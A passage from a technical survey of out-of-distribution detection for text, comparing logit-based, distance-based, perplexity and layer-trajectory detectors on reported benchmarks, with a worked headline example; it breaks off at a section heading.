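Familiar inputs tend to have low energy and a large top logit, which partly cancel when added to give the log of the softmax score. On image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, using energy instead of the softmax score cut the average FPR@95 from 51.0 to 33.0 per cent, although AUROC fell on two of the six OOD datasets.

Liu and colleagues argue that energy is aligned with the probability density of the inputs. But adding the same amount to every logit of a text changes its energy without changing the classifier's training loss, so training doesn't directly determine the energy. On text, energy's advantage over softmax probability can vanish. In *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large separately on four datasets (SST-2, IMDB, 20 Newsgroups and the TREC-10 question set)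 and used texts from other tasks as OOD. The average FPR@95 was 35.0 per cent for softmax probability and 34.7 per cent for energy.

Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, traced overconfidence in an image classifier to a few outsized numbers in the embedding. OOD images produced more of these than ID images did, and they inflated the logits. ReAct caps each coordinate of the embedding at a constant $c$ before the last layer:

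$$\bar{h} = \min(h, c), \qquad \bar{f} = W^\top \bar{h} + b$$

The detector then usually computes the energy from $\bar{f}$. The developer stores only $c$, typically set so that 90 per cent of the coordinates of ID embeddings lie below it. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, this cap reduced the average FPR@95 from 58.4 to 31.4 per cent. A cap at the 65th percentile raised it to 74.6 per cent, because a cap that low also distorts the embeddings of ordinary inputs. The mathematical analysis of ReAct assumes that no coordinate is negative, which is true of the image network used on ImageNet. RoBERTa's embeddings have both positive and negative coordinates, so a cap trims only the upper end of their range.

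### Distances between embeddings

Other detectors skip the logits and measure how far a text's embedding lies from those of the training texts. Lee and colleagues model each class as a Gaussian cloud with its own mean $\mu_c$, and give all the clouds the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The OOD score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean:

$$M(x) = \min_c\, (h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c)$$

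The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ adjusts for spread, so a step in a direction where ID texts vary a lot adds less to the score than an equal step in a direction where they hardly vary. (Zhou and colleagues print the score with an extra minus sign, which would give the most typical texts the highest score.) For 20 classes and RoBERTa-base embeddings, which have 768 coordinates, the developer stores about 15,000 numbers for the means and about 590,000 for the covariance.

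The argument for this score is that softmax measures which side of a class boundary an input lies on, and can assign very high confidence to inputs far from any training data. However, Lee and colleagues' main results also depend on making a small change to the input and combining weighted scores from several layers. With CIFAR-10 as ID and photographs of house numbers as OOD, the distance alone had an FPR@95 of 45.5 per cent, compared with 13.5 for ODIN. Adding both steps reduced it to 3.6. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments on text, the distance alone did much better, with an average FPR@95 of 7.3 per cent.

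Mahalanobis distance becomes unreliable when a class doesn't form a single Gaussian, or when there are too few texts to estimate $\Sigma$ well. It also tends to perform poorly on unseen classes that resemble known ones. A variant called relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance under one Gaussian fitted to all the ID data, which cancels variation common to all classes. According to *SABRE*, this improves results on near-OOD inputs.

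Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, drop the Gaussian assumption after finding that the embeddings of their image classifier failed a test for it. They scale every embedding to length one, $z = h / \lVert h \rVert$, and use the distance to the $k$-th nearest training embedding:

$$r_k(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

A text scores low if at least $k$ training texts lie close to it, whatever shape the class's embeddings form. The developer must keep an embedding for every training text. For 66,000 headlines and RoBERTa-base, that takes a manageable 200 megabytes or so, and approximate search software keeps the lookup fast. With a small $k$, one stray training text can make an odd input look familiar, while a large $k$ gives high scores to texts on rare but legitimate topics. The image experiments used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k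 = 200$ for CIFAR-100.

With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution (ID) data, the average FPR@95 across five out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets was 29.2 per cent for nearest neighbours and 37.9 per cent for Mahalanobis distance. But Mahalanobis distance did better than nearest neighbours on three of the five datasets, and far worse on the other two.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier sorts headlines into sport and politics using two-dimensional embeddings. The sport class has two football headlines at (4, 3) and (5, 3) and two tennis headlines at (4, −3) and (5, −3). The four politics headlines are at (−4, 3), (−5, 3), (−4, −3) and (−5, −3). The sport logit is half the first coordinate, and the politics logit is minus half of it. A text at (4, 3) therefore has logits of 2 and −2, which give a sport probability of $1/(1 + e^{-4}) = 0.982$.

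The model places a new cooking headline at (4.5, 0), in the empty space between football and tennis. Its sport probability is 0.989, higher than that of some real sport headlines. The mean of the sport class is also (4.5, 0), so the headline's Mahalanobis distance is zero and it looks as typical of sport as a headline can. Nearest-neighbour distance does show that it is unusual. When embeddings are scaled to length one, the cooking headline is 0.53 from its closest neighbour, whereas each training headline has a neighbour within about 0.10.

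If the model had placed the headline at (9, 6) instead, the two distances would have swapped roles. The shared covariance has a variance of 0.25 along the first axis and 9 along the second, so the Mahalanobis distance is

$$\frac{(9 - 4.5)^2}{0.25} + \frac{(6 - 0)^2}{9} = 81 + 4 = 85$$

Every training headline has a distance of 2. But the cooking headline's embedding, (9, 6), points in almost the same direction as those of the football headlines, so after scaling all embeddings to length one, the cooking headline seems to be among them.

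| | Softmax score, $1 - \max p$ | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbour ($k = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score among training headlines | 0.018 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Cooking headline at (4.5, 0) | 0.011 | 0 | **0.53** |
| Cooking headline at (9, 6) | 0.0001 | **85** | 0.05 |

(Bold marks scores above those of all the training headlines.)

Softmax and energy each miss the headline in both places. At (9, 6) the energy is −4.5, lower than that of any training headline, so the text looks more familiar than real sport. ReAct with a cap of 5 would move it to (5, 5) and raise the energy to −2.5, which is ordinary for a training headline. Nearest-neighbour distance would catch the headline in both places if embeddings weren't scaled to length one. But Sun and colleagues found that this scaling was important to the method's success on real image embeddings. An unrelated text is also much less likely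 to point in the same direction as a training text when embeddings have hundreds of coordinates instead of two.

### Changing how the classifier trains

If the embeddings don't separate unfamiliar texts, a developer can retrain the model so that they do. Contrastive training adds a term to the usual classification loss that pulls texts of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. It needs no OOD texts. In the margin loss of Zhou and colleagues, each text $i$ in a training batch contributes

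$$\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{p \in P_i} \lVert h_i - h_p \rVert^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{|N_i|}\sum_{n \in N_i} \max\left(0,\ \xi - \lVert h_i - h_n \rVert^2\right)$$

where $P_i$ holds the other texts of its class and $N_i$ the texts of other classes. The margin $\xi$ is the largest squared distance between two texts of the same class in the batch. In the headline example $\xi$ would be 37, and every sport headline is already at least 64 from every politics headline in squared distance. Only the pulling term would act, drawing football and tennis together into one compact cloud that suits Mahalanobis distance better.

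The margin loss reduced the average FPR@95 of Mahalanobis distance from 7.3 to 1.7 per cent and left the classifier's accuracy almost unchanged. With softmax probability as the score, the same training lowered the average FPR@95 only from 35.0 to 33.7 per cent, so the benefit depends on measuring distances. A more standard contrastive loss, which compares the angles between embeddings, raised the Mahalanobis average to 10.5 per cent.

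These figures come from cross-task pairs, such as film reviews against questions. Zhou and colleagues also held out one class of a dataset as OOD, and no method they tried reached an AUROC of 80 per cent. On 20 Newsgroups the margin loss lowered FPR@95 only from 74.1 to 72.7 per cent, and on TREC-10 it raised FPR@95. They deliberately left out background shift, treating SST-2 and IMDB as ID for each other. Chen and colleagues did test background shift, where a similar objective had the mixed effect described earlier.

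Outlier exposure, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues introduced earlier, trains on real texts from outside the task. The loss for a classifier with $C$ classes is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} \log p_i(x')\right]$$

The second term is smallest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over the classes. Training used single sentences from Wikipedia as outliers and $\lambda = 1$, and the detector at test time was still softmax probability. FPR90, with OOD as the positive class, fell from 43.5 to 0.8 per cent for a question classifier and from 74.9 to 27.3 per cent for a classifier of SST film reviews. The variety of the outliers matters. In an image experiment that used artificially distorted images as outliers, the classifier memorised the distortion and detected other unfamiliar images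 no better than before.

Rawat and colleagues object that a large general corpus may overlap with the OOD test data, which makes a detector look better than it is, or with the ID data, which trains the classifier to be unsure about texts it should handle. Their method, PnPOOD, generates the outliers instead. A language model continues the first two tokens of an ID sentence, steered by a list of words from another field such as science. For example, a post about Unix software that opens with "This article" becomes a sentence about climate research. A filter then keeps the generated sentences whose embeddings lie near the edge of the ID data, since training on these should best help the classifier learn where its domain ends.

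Rawat and colleagues tested PnPOOD on three domains of 20 Newsgroups (computers, sport and politics), training on one at a time and treating each of the others as OOD. With OOD again as the positive class, FPR@90 averaged over the six pairs was 69 per cent for plain softmax, 28 with real posts about science and religion as outliers, and 22 with generated outliers. Most of the improvement therefore came from using outliers at all. The developer still has to supply the word lists, which requires some idea of what lies outside the domain.

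Newer language models can write outliers without that steering method. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) used such models to write training outliers for tasks including sentiment and toxicity classification. Across nine pairs of datasets, they report much lower false positive rates than the baselines, sometimes zero.

### How the scores compared on text in 2023

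Baran and colleagues ran eight post-hoc detectors on the same RoBERTa-base classifiers, which they fine-tuned five times per task with different random seeds. The eight included softmax probability, energy, ReAct, nearest neighbours and virtual-logit matching (ViM), but not Mahalanobis distance or temperature scaling. ViM combines the logits with the part of the embedding that falls outside the main directions of the training data. One set of tests used the headline pairs described earlier. The other tested semantic shift with the newsgroup domains from PnPOOD and, separately, background shift between three sets of reviews.

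| FPR@95, per cent | Softmax | Energy | ReAct | Nearest neighbours | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines → unseen categories | 82.3 | 75.2 | 75.3 | 73.9 | **71.5** |
| Headlines → tweets | 77.3 | 55.7 | 55.3 | **34.4** | 57.8 |
| Headlines → IMDB | 19.6 | 2.4 | 2.2 | **0.2** | 86.5 |
| Computers → politics | 55.9 | 20.9 | 21.3 | 17.3 | **7.2** |
| IMDB → Yelp | 92.3 | 92.8 | 92.6 | 15.1 | **8.2** |
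| SST-2 → IMDB | **77.7** | 79.6 | 79.1 | 88.3 | 79.0 |

(The ID data stand before the arrow, and bold marks the lowest value in each row. Baran and colleagues don't say which class is positive for FPR@95.)

ReAct barely differs from energy in any row, so its large gain on ImageNet did not transfer to these classifiers. Energy clearly beats softmax on new topics but not on background shift. With IMDB as ID and Yelp business reviews as OOD, all three logit-based scores are close to random, while the two detectors that use the embedding directly do far better.

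Neither ViM nor nearest neighbours is reliable on every pair of datasets. ViM fails badly when the classifier was trained on headlines of about ten words and the OOD texts are long reviews. With SST-2 as ID and IMDB as OOD, nearest neighbours had the best AUROC of the five detectors but the worst FPR@95, which varied by 11 points between training runs. Two detectors outside the table, DICE and KL-matching, were usually worse than plain softmax, and DICE sometimes had an AUROC below 30 per cent, far worse than guessing.

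Baran and colleagues also made nonsense headlines by shuffling words within each ID category. The best detector, nearest neighbours, separated these from real headlines with an AUROC of only 67.6 per cent, though a person would spot most of them at once. The embeddings seem to depend more on which words occur than on their order, so nonsense headlines made of familiar words get embeddings similar to those of real ones.

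The benchmark used the settings recommended in the original papers, most of them chosen for images, so some detectors might do better with tuning. Its results can be compared only roughly with those of PnPOOD, because the classifiers differ. With computers as ID and politics as OOD, PnPOOD raised the AUROC of softmax probability from 63 to 93 per cent. In the benchmark, softmax on a fine-tuned RoBERTa reached 91.5 per cent without any outliers, and nearest neighbours reached 97.0. A better encoder therefore seems to provide much of the improvement that PnPOOD got from generated outliers.

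### Embeddings from larger language models

Xiao and Fan (2025), in *Text-ADBench*, tested that idea more broadly by varying the encoder. They ran a range of anomaly detectors on up to 33 embeddings of each dataset and compared the results. The embeddings came from models ranging from the early GloVe and BERT to Llama 3, Mistral and OpenAI's embedding models. The task has no class labels, so softmax, energy and ReAct cannot be used. They report AUROC and AUPR rather than FPR@95.

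The quality of the embedding strongly affected the results. On embeddings from large language models, detectors based on deep learning did no better than simple ones such as nearest neighbours. Xiao and Fan also found that scores across embeddings, detectors and datasets follow a few common patterns, so a developer can test some combinations and predict the scores for the rest. Trying several encoders therefore takes fewer tests, and it looks like a better use of effort than building a more elaborate detector on top of one.

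## How can a language model's own probabilities and token vectors reveal unfamiliar text?

A model that writes summaries or translations has no list of classes, so detectors for it can't use scores based on class logits. They instead use either the probability the model assigns to each token it writes or the vector it uses to represent each token.

### Perplexity

The simplest score is perplexity. For a text of $T$ tokens,

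$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $x_t$. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as unsure about the next token as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely ones. Dividing by $T$ removes the direct effect of length. The score needs no labels and no stored training texts, and it costs almost nothing, because standard software already computes the sum as the model's training loss. For a summariser or a translator, the developer usually calculates perplexity over the model's own output, with each probability conditioned on the input as well.

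Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested this on PEGASUS, a summarisation model that they fine-tuned on XSUM, a set of BBC articles with short summaries. Perplexity separated Reddit stories from BBC articles with an AUROC of 90.9 per cent. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail the AUROC was 42.4 per cent, worse than guessing, because the model's summaries of these articles tended to have lower perplexity than its summaries of BBC articles. The same shift produced the "All images are copyrighted" summaries, and a model that has begun a stock sentence like this can give each remaining word a very high probability.

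Low perplexity can mean that a text is familiar to the model or only that it is predictable. A children's story in plain, repetitive sentences may well have a lower perplexity than a court judgment, even for a model fine-tuned on court judgments. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) addresses a related problem, how to tell whether a model has trained on a particular text, where the same ambiguity arises. Natural language repeats so many patterns that a text can get a low loss without having been in the training data.

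Even a perfect model of the ID texts could assign low perplexity to OOD text. If a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, with a perplexity of 1.11. A sequence with the expected ten tails has a perplexity of 1.38. A detector that flags high perplexity would therefore treat the all-heads sequence as the most familiar, although the coin produces it only about three times in 100,000 attempts. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) explains high likelihoods on OOD inputs by noting that nearly all the probability lies in a "typical set" away from the single most likely input. Flagging unusually low perplexity as well would catch the all-heads sequence but still miss OOD text whose perplexity falls in the ordinary range.

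### Comparing two models' probabilities

A second model can help to separate predictability from familiarity. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, score a text by the ratio of its probability under a base model, $p_\theta$, to its probability under the same model after fine-tuning on ID text, $p_{\theta'}$:

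$$S(x) = \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta'}(x)}$$

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, justifies this method. If we knew the true distributions of ID and OOD texts, the best test would rank texts by $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$. Nobody knows $p_{\text{out}}$, so Zhang and colleagues substitute the probability from the base model, which was trained on a very wide range of human writing. Using plain likelihood amounts to assuming that OOD texts are random strings, all equally likely, which is a much worse substitute.

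Taking logarithms shows what cancels. The probability of a text is a product over its tokens, so the log of the ratio is a sum:

$$\log S(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\theta'}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

Suppose the fine-tuning texts are legal documents. After "New", both models might give "York" a probability of 0.6, so that token contributes nothing. Both might give an uncommon surname a probability of 0.0001, which would add 9.2 to the sum inside perplexity but also contributes nothing here. The word "plaintiff" might have a probability of 0.001 under the base model and 0.01 under the fine-tuned one, which contributes −2.3 and makes the text look more familiar. Grammar, set phrases and rare names cancel out to the extent that fine-tuning left their probabilities unchanged.

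The effect of length cancels only partly, because a longer text still has more terms, but those terms can now be positive or negative. On average, $\log S$ is at most zero for texts that the fine-tuned model would write and at least zero for texts that the base model would write. A long text therefore tends to provide more evidence in the right direction instead of just looking more unusual.

Zhang and colleagues tested the ratio with Llama 2 and Mistral models. The table shows their results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

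| FPR@95, per cent | Plain likelihood | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups → SST-2 | 99.9 | **0.0** |
| 20 Newsgroups → IMDB | 93.2 | **0.1** |
| ROSTD, unsupported requests | 16.8 | **2.3** |
| SNIPS, two held-out intents | 39.1 | **2.9** |
| CLINC150, out-of-scope requests | 53.8 | **38.4** |
| Enron emails → spam | 79.8 | **4.3** |
| SpamAssassin emails → spam | **9.6** | 29.6 |
| Text messages → spam | **8.8** | 48.7 |

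(Bold marks the lower value. Zhang and colleagues don't specify the positive class when they describe the metric.)

The first two rows make the ratio look better than it should, because the plain likelihood is not averaged over tokens. Newsgroup posts are much longer than SST-2 reviews, so the plain likelihood ranks them almost exactly backwards. Perplexity would have been a fairer comparison. Uppaal and colleagues' distance-based detector also had an FPR@95 close to zero on these dataset pairs, so the pairs hardly distinguish good methods from each other. CLINC150 is harder, and an earlier detector that used its intent labels had an FPR@95 of 9.2 per cent.

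The ratio did worse than plain likelihood on two of the three spam datasets. Zhang and colleagues point out that spammers deliberately misspell words to evade filters, and that SpamAssassin emails contain a lot of structured header data. Neither is ordinary language, so the base model approximates them poorly. Length may also contribute, since plain likelihood makes longer messages look more unusual. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on examples of spam, the ratio's FPR@95 fell to 0.5 per cent or less on all three datasets, but the ratio was then comparing two known classes.

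Short questions contain too little text for the ratio to work well. For a Llama 2 model specialised in mathematics, the ratio separated maths problems from general reading-comprehension questions with an AUROC of only 21 per cent. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the fine-tuned model answer each question first, because it tends to answer unfamiliar questions badly. For example, when asked whether there are nuclear power plants in the US, the maths model calculated a number. The ratio for the answer alone raised the AUROC to 64 per cent, and the ratio for the answer given the question raised it to 74 per cent. With a legal model, the answer alone did better, at 91 per cent against 39 per cent. Only the answer-alone ratio always beat chance, but its FPR@95 for the maths model on these questions was still 89 per cent.

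Shaheen and Mendelson later ran the likelihood ratio on two Gemma 2 models, as a baseline for a detector built on sparse-autoencoder features. With 20 Newsgroups as ID and other datasets as OOD, the ratio's FPR@95 stayed below 2 per cent. It rose to between 56 and 64 per cent on CLINC150, and to between 67 and 80 per cent when one topic from AG News was ID and the other three were OOD. One possible reason, based on the derivation above, is that fine-tuning on business news also teaches the model how news articles sound in general, which makes sports news more probable too. The ratio then falls for both, so only the difference in topic separates them.

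### Averaging token vectors

Ren and colleagues turned to the model's vectors after perplexity failed. PEGASUS has an encoder, which reads the article, and a decoder, which writes the summary. They averaged the encoder's final vectors over the article to get an input embedding, and the decoder's final vectors over the summary to get an output embedding. Because there were no classes to model separately, they fitted one Gaussian to each kind of embedding and scored a text by its embedding's Mahalanobis distance from the corresponding Gaussian.

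They then subtracted the distance to a second Gaussian fitted to C4, a broad collection of web text. Up to constants, a squared Mahalanobis distance is minus twice the log of a Gaussian density, so the difference is again a likelihood ratio, but between two distributions of vectors. For CNN and Daily Mail articles, the subtraction raised the AUROC from 65.1 to 82.8 per cent for input embeddings and from 94.4 to 95.8 per cent for output embeddings. A simple classifier trained to tell ID embeddings from C4 embeddings reached 99.7 per cent for input embeddings and 98.9 per cent for output embeddings, although its scores separated other news articles less clearly from dialogue.

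On English-to-French translation, input embeddings generally worked better than output embeddings. No method identified legal texts as OOD, and relative distance computed on input embeddings had an AUROC of only 38.9 per cent on them. Nearly half the distinct words in the legal texts also appeared in the training data, a larger share than for any other test set.

Perplexity still helped to predict summary quality. Across ID and OOD articles together, its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.30, compared with 0.39 for the relative distance on outputs. Adding the two scores' percentile ranks raised the correlation to 0.42, so the combined score was better for filtering out bad summaries, as opposed to unfamiliar articles.

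Averaging a text's token vectors can also hide what makes the text unusual. Hofmann and colleagues show this with two-token texts, where each token's vector has two numbers. Every ID text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every OOD text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). The ID tokens are easy to tell from the OOD tokens, but the average is close to (0, 0) for every text. No detector that uses only the averages can separate the two groups.

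### How AP-OOD pools tokens

AP-OOD, short for attention pooling for OOD detection, starts by rewriting the Mahalanobis distance between a text's average vector $\bar{z}$ and the training average $\mu$ as a sum over directions:

$$d^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{D} \left(w_j^\top \bar{z} - w_j^\top \mu\right)^2$$

The vectors $w_j$ can be the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, each divided by the square root of its eigenvalue. Each term then measures how far the text lies from the training average along one direction, in units of the standard deviation in that direction.

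The method then gives each direction its own weighted average of the token vectors $z_1, \dots, z_S$:

$$\bar{z}_j = \sum_{s=1}^{S} a_{js}\, z_s, \qquad a_{js} = \frac{e^{\beta\, w_j^\top z_s}}{\sum_{r} e^{\beta\, w_j^\top z_r}}$$

Tokens that point along $w_j$ get more weight. With $\beta = 0$, all tokens count equally and the result is the plain mean, while with a large $\beta$ the result depends almost entirely on the token with the largest weight. AP-OOD pools all the tokens of the training corpus in the same way to get a reference point $\mu_j$ for each direction.

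In the toy case, take $w = (1, 1)$ and $\beta = 1$. The two tokens of an ID text have projections of 2 and −2, and the weights are 0.98 and 0.02, so the pooled projection is about 1.93. The corpus as a whole gives the same value, so ID texts have a distance near zero. Both tokens of an OOD text have a projection of 0, which gives a squared distance of $1.93^2$, or about 3.7. (Hofmann and colleagues' own toy experiment sets the weights by Euclidean distance, but it separates the groups in much the same way.)

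AP-OOD learns the $w_j$ from $N$ ID texts by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d^2(x_i) - \sum_{j=1}^{M} \log \lVert w_j \rVert^2$$

where $M$ is the number of directions, or heads. The first term makes ID distances small. On its own it would shrink every $w_j$ to zero, and the second term prevents that. The plain-mean case shows how the two balance. If ID averages have variance $v$ along some direction, a vector of length $a$ in that direction contributes $a^2 v - \log a^2$, which is smallest when $a^2 = 1/v$. This is the same scaling by spread that the Mahalanobis distance uses. The language model itself stays frozen throughout. At test time the log terms are the same for every text, so $d^2$ alone decides the ranking. In the full version each head can hold several vectors, and the softmax runs over every pairing of a token with a vector.

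If the developer has $N'$ outlier texts as well, AP-OOD treats $e^{-d^2}$ as the probability that a text is ID and trains on a different loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}} = \frac{1}{N+N'}\left[\sum_{\text{ID}} d^2(x_i) - \lambda \sum_{\text{outliers}} \log\left(1 - e^{-d^2(x_i)}\right)\right]$$

The second sum penalises outliers that lie close to the ID data, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. Hofmann and colleagues call the version without this term unsupervised. They still chose its settings, including $\beta$, by testing how well they detected held-out texts from the outlier dataset, so a developer with only ID texts could not repeat the procedure exactly.

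### What AP-OOD achieved

The gain was large on summarisation. Hofmann and colleagues used PEGASUS fine-tuned on XSUM and compared AP-OOD with detectors including Deep SVDD, which trains a small network to map ID vectors close to a central point and scores a text by its distance from that point.

| FPR@95, per cent | CNN/Daily Mail | Other news | Reddit | Dialogues | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
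| Mahalanobis, input | 92.2 | 64.0 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 39.7 |
| Deep SVDD, input | 74.2 | 36.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 27.8 |
| AP-OOD, input | **12.9** | **5.8** | **0.0** | **0.0** | **4.7** |
| Perplexity, output | 77.8 | 79.4 | 48.3 | 47.4 | 63.2 |
| Deep SVDD, output | 77.7 | **20.7** | 9.3 | 21.7 | 32.3 |
| AP-OOD, output | **29.6** | 28.2 | **3.2** | **4.1** | **16.3** |

(Bold marks the lowest value for inputs and for outputs. The conference abstract by Hofmann and colleagues gives a mean of 5.9 per cent for the input version.)

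Almost all the improvement on inputs came from news articles, since the older detectors already caught Reddit posts and dialogues. Setting $\beta$ to zero raised the input mean to 58.6 per cent, which is worse than ordinary Mahalanobis distance, so the benefit comes from the attention weights and not simply from learning the directions. Hofmann and colleagues examined those weights and found it hard to trace a text's score to particular tokens, although the toy case might suggest that the weights would point to the odd words.

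The comparison on outputs is less reliable. In these experiments, Mahalanobis distance on outputs had an AUROC of 62.7 per cent for CNN and Daily Mail articles, whereas Ren and colleagues had reported 94.4 per cent for the same kind of model and data. AP-OOD's 93.5 per cent is far above the first figure but slightly below the second. The two Mahalanobis results may differ because Ren and colleagues fitted their Gaussian to human-written reference summaries, while Hofmann and colleagues describe using vectors from generated ones.

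Translation was much harder. The next table shows output scores for a model trained on WMT15 English–French, with entropy as an extra baseline. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens.

| FPR@95, per cent | Perplexity | Entropy | AP-OOD | AP-OOD trained with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information technology | 44.9 | 68.7 | **26.4** | 19.5 |
| Film subtitles | 51.3 | 75.8 | **49.4** | 30.0 |
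| Medical texts | 70.5 | 90.2 | **62.3** | 80.5 |
| Koran | 91.7 | **55.0** | 80.5 | 13.7 |
| Law | 90.8 | 93.8 | **88.2** | 97.2 |
| News discussions | 85.1 | **76.6** | 80.4 | 51.9 |
| News, 2014 | 96.7 | **85.4** | 94.2 | 66.3 |
| Mean | 77.1 | 77.9 | **70.4** | 51.3 |

(Bold marks the lowest of the first three columns. The mean includes a second set of news discussions with similar results.)

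When trained without outliers, AP-OOD had an FPR@95 above 80 per cent on five of the eight test sets, and entropy did better on four of those five. These results may be partly due to the test sets. Ren and colleagues used the 2014 news set both as OOD data and to measure ordinary translation quality, so it is doubtful that a detector should flag it. Training on outliers from ParaCrawl, a collection of translated web pages, lowered AP-OOD's mean FPR@95 to 51.3 per cent but made its results on medical and legal texts clearly worse.

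On translation, perplexity had a better mean FPR@95 than every embedding method except AP-OOD, although it had done badly on summaries. The next best embedding method, nearest neighbours on inputs, had 80.3 per cent. Hofmann and colleagues explain that a source sentence leaves few choices of translation, so uncertainty about the next word is more likely to mean that the model is translating poorly. An article allows many good summaries, so a model can be uncertain about the next word even when it can summarise the article well. Perplexity's performance can also vary greatly between translation models. Its AUROC for film subtitles was 91.3 per cent with this model and 35.9 per cent with the one that Ren and colleagues trained on the same dataset for 20 times as many steps.

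The third test is the Pythia-160M comparison described earlier, which used the model's training corpus, the Pile, as the ID data. AP-OOD had the lowest mean FPR@95 at 55.8 per cent, slightly below perplexity at 59.3. Mahalanobis distance had 76.1 per cent, and nearest neighbours and Deep SVDD both had about 90. All five detectors had an FPR@95 of at least 86 per cent on company reports and at least 72 per cent on 4Chan posts. On the 4Chan posts, the best detector by AUROC was not the best by FPR@95.

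AP-OOD is fast, taking 6.6 milliseconds for a batch of 32 texts of 512 tokens, compared with 0.5 milliseconds for Mahalanobis distance, 28 milliseconds for the PEGASUS encoder and 35 seconds for writing the summaries. The input version can therefore reject a text before the slow step of writing a summary, whereas the output version can only run after it.

More elaborate detectors may have less advantage over simple ones as language models get larger. Barkley and colleagues compared plain Mahalanobis distance with a detector that learns the local shape of the ID data, using no labels or fine-tuning. With BERT vectors, each detector did better on one of the two text datasets. With vectors from Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, both improved as the model grew, and the gap between them almost closed. They tested only two text datasets and didn't include AP-OOD, but their result agrees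 with Xiao and Fan's finding that a good encoder matters more than a sophisticated detector.

### Following the vectors through the layers

Mathematics is hard for all these embedding methods. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, note that quite different problems have answers that look alike, which they call pattern collapse. For example, $1 + 3$ and $\int_1^3 x\,dx$ both equal 4. The answers in their maths datasets used 58 distinct tokens on average, compared with about 2,000 in translations and summaries. Embedding the questions did not help much either. A sentence encoder gave "2+3+4=?" a higher similarity to a product of powers of $x$ and $y$ than to "8-0+9=?".

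Wang and colleagues therefore look at how the output's average vector changes from layer to layer. If $y_l$ is that vector at layer $l$ and $f(y_l)$ is its Mahalanobis distance from ID vectors at the same layer, their trajectory volatility (TV) score for a model with $L$ layers is

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \left|f(y_l) - f(y_{l-1})\right|$$

After Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, its token vectors changed little across the later layers on new MultiArith problems, perhaps because most of the computation was already done. On other mathematics, the vectors kept changing through those layers.

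With OOD as the positive class, the TV score on Llama had an average FPR@95 of 5.2 per cent across five areas of harder mathematics, such as geometry and number theory, compared with 53.1 per cent for perplexity, the best baseline. On five other sets of word problems, which are closer to MultiArith, the TV score had 28.4 per cent and the best baseline had 84.7. The TV score also did better on GPT-2 XL, with 24.1 per cent on the harder mathematics and 13.8 on the word problems, against 49.3 and 52.9 for the best baseline. Smoothing the score helped GPT-2 XL on the harder mathematics but raised Llama's FPR@95 from 5.2 to 41.8 per cent, even though Wang and colleagues tried five degrees of smoothing and reported the best.

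These gains are large, but they come from a small test. MultiArith has 600 problems, of which 240 were left for testing, so 5.2 per cent is 12 or 13 wrongly flagged problems. Wang and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 random samples, but they redrew only the OOD problems, so their narrow error ranges leave out the uncertainty from the ID problems. They also counted a dataset as OOD if it exceeded the base model's abilities, so the score may detect problems that are difficult for the model, which isn't the same as detecting unfamiliar ones.

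Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, adapted the TV score from outputs to inputs and tested it on a small Qwen3 model. With ID and OOD texts matched for length, its AUROC was 80.5 per cent for spam but 53.3 for jailbreak prompts, 41.5 for hate speech and 41.1 for toxic chat. The score was designed for mathematical outputs, so these results don't contradict the original ones, but they show that it won't necessarily work on other inputs.

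Saghir also studied why a distance can rank texts backwards, using a different score based on nine features of how vectors change across layers. A group's mean squared distance from the ID reference equals the squared distance of its centre from that reference plus the group's spread around its centre. For example, ordinary texts with a squared centre distance of 0 and a spread of 9 have a mean of 9, while hateful texts with a squared centre distance of 2 and a spread of 5 have a mean of 7, so the hateful texts look more ordinary on average. The hate-speech data followed this pattern, and the distance had an AUROC of 44.4 per cent, compared with 64.4 per cent for a classifier trained with labels on the same features. Artificially giving both groups the same spread raised the distance's AUROC to 54.5 per cent for hate speech but lowered it from 74.2 to 63.6 per cent for spam. This adjustment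 also requires knowing in advance which texts are OOD.

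## Why can fine-tuning make a detector miss a change of domain?

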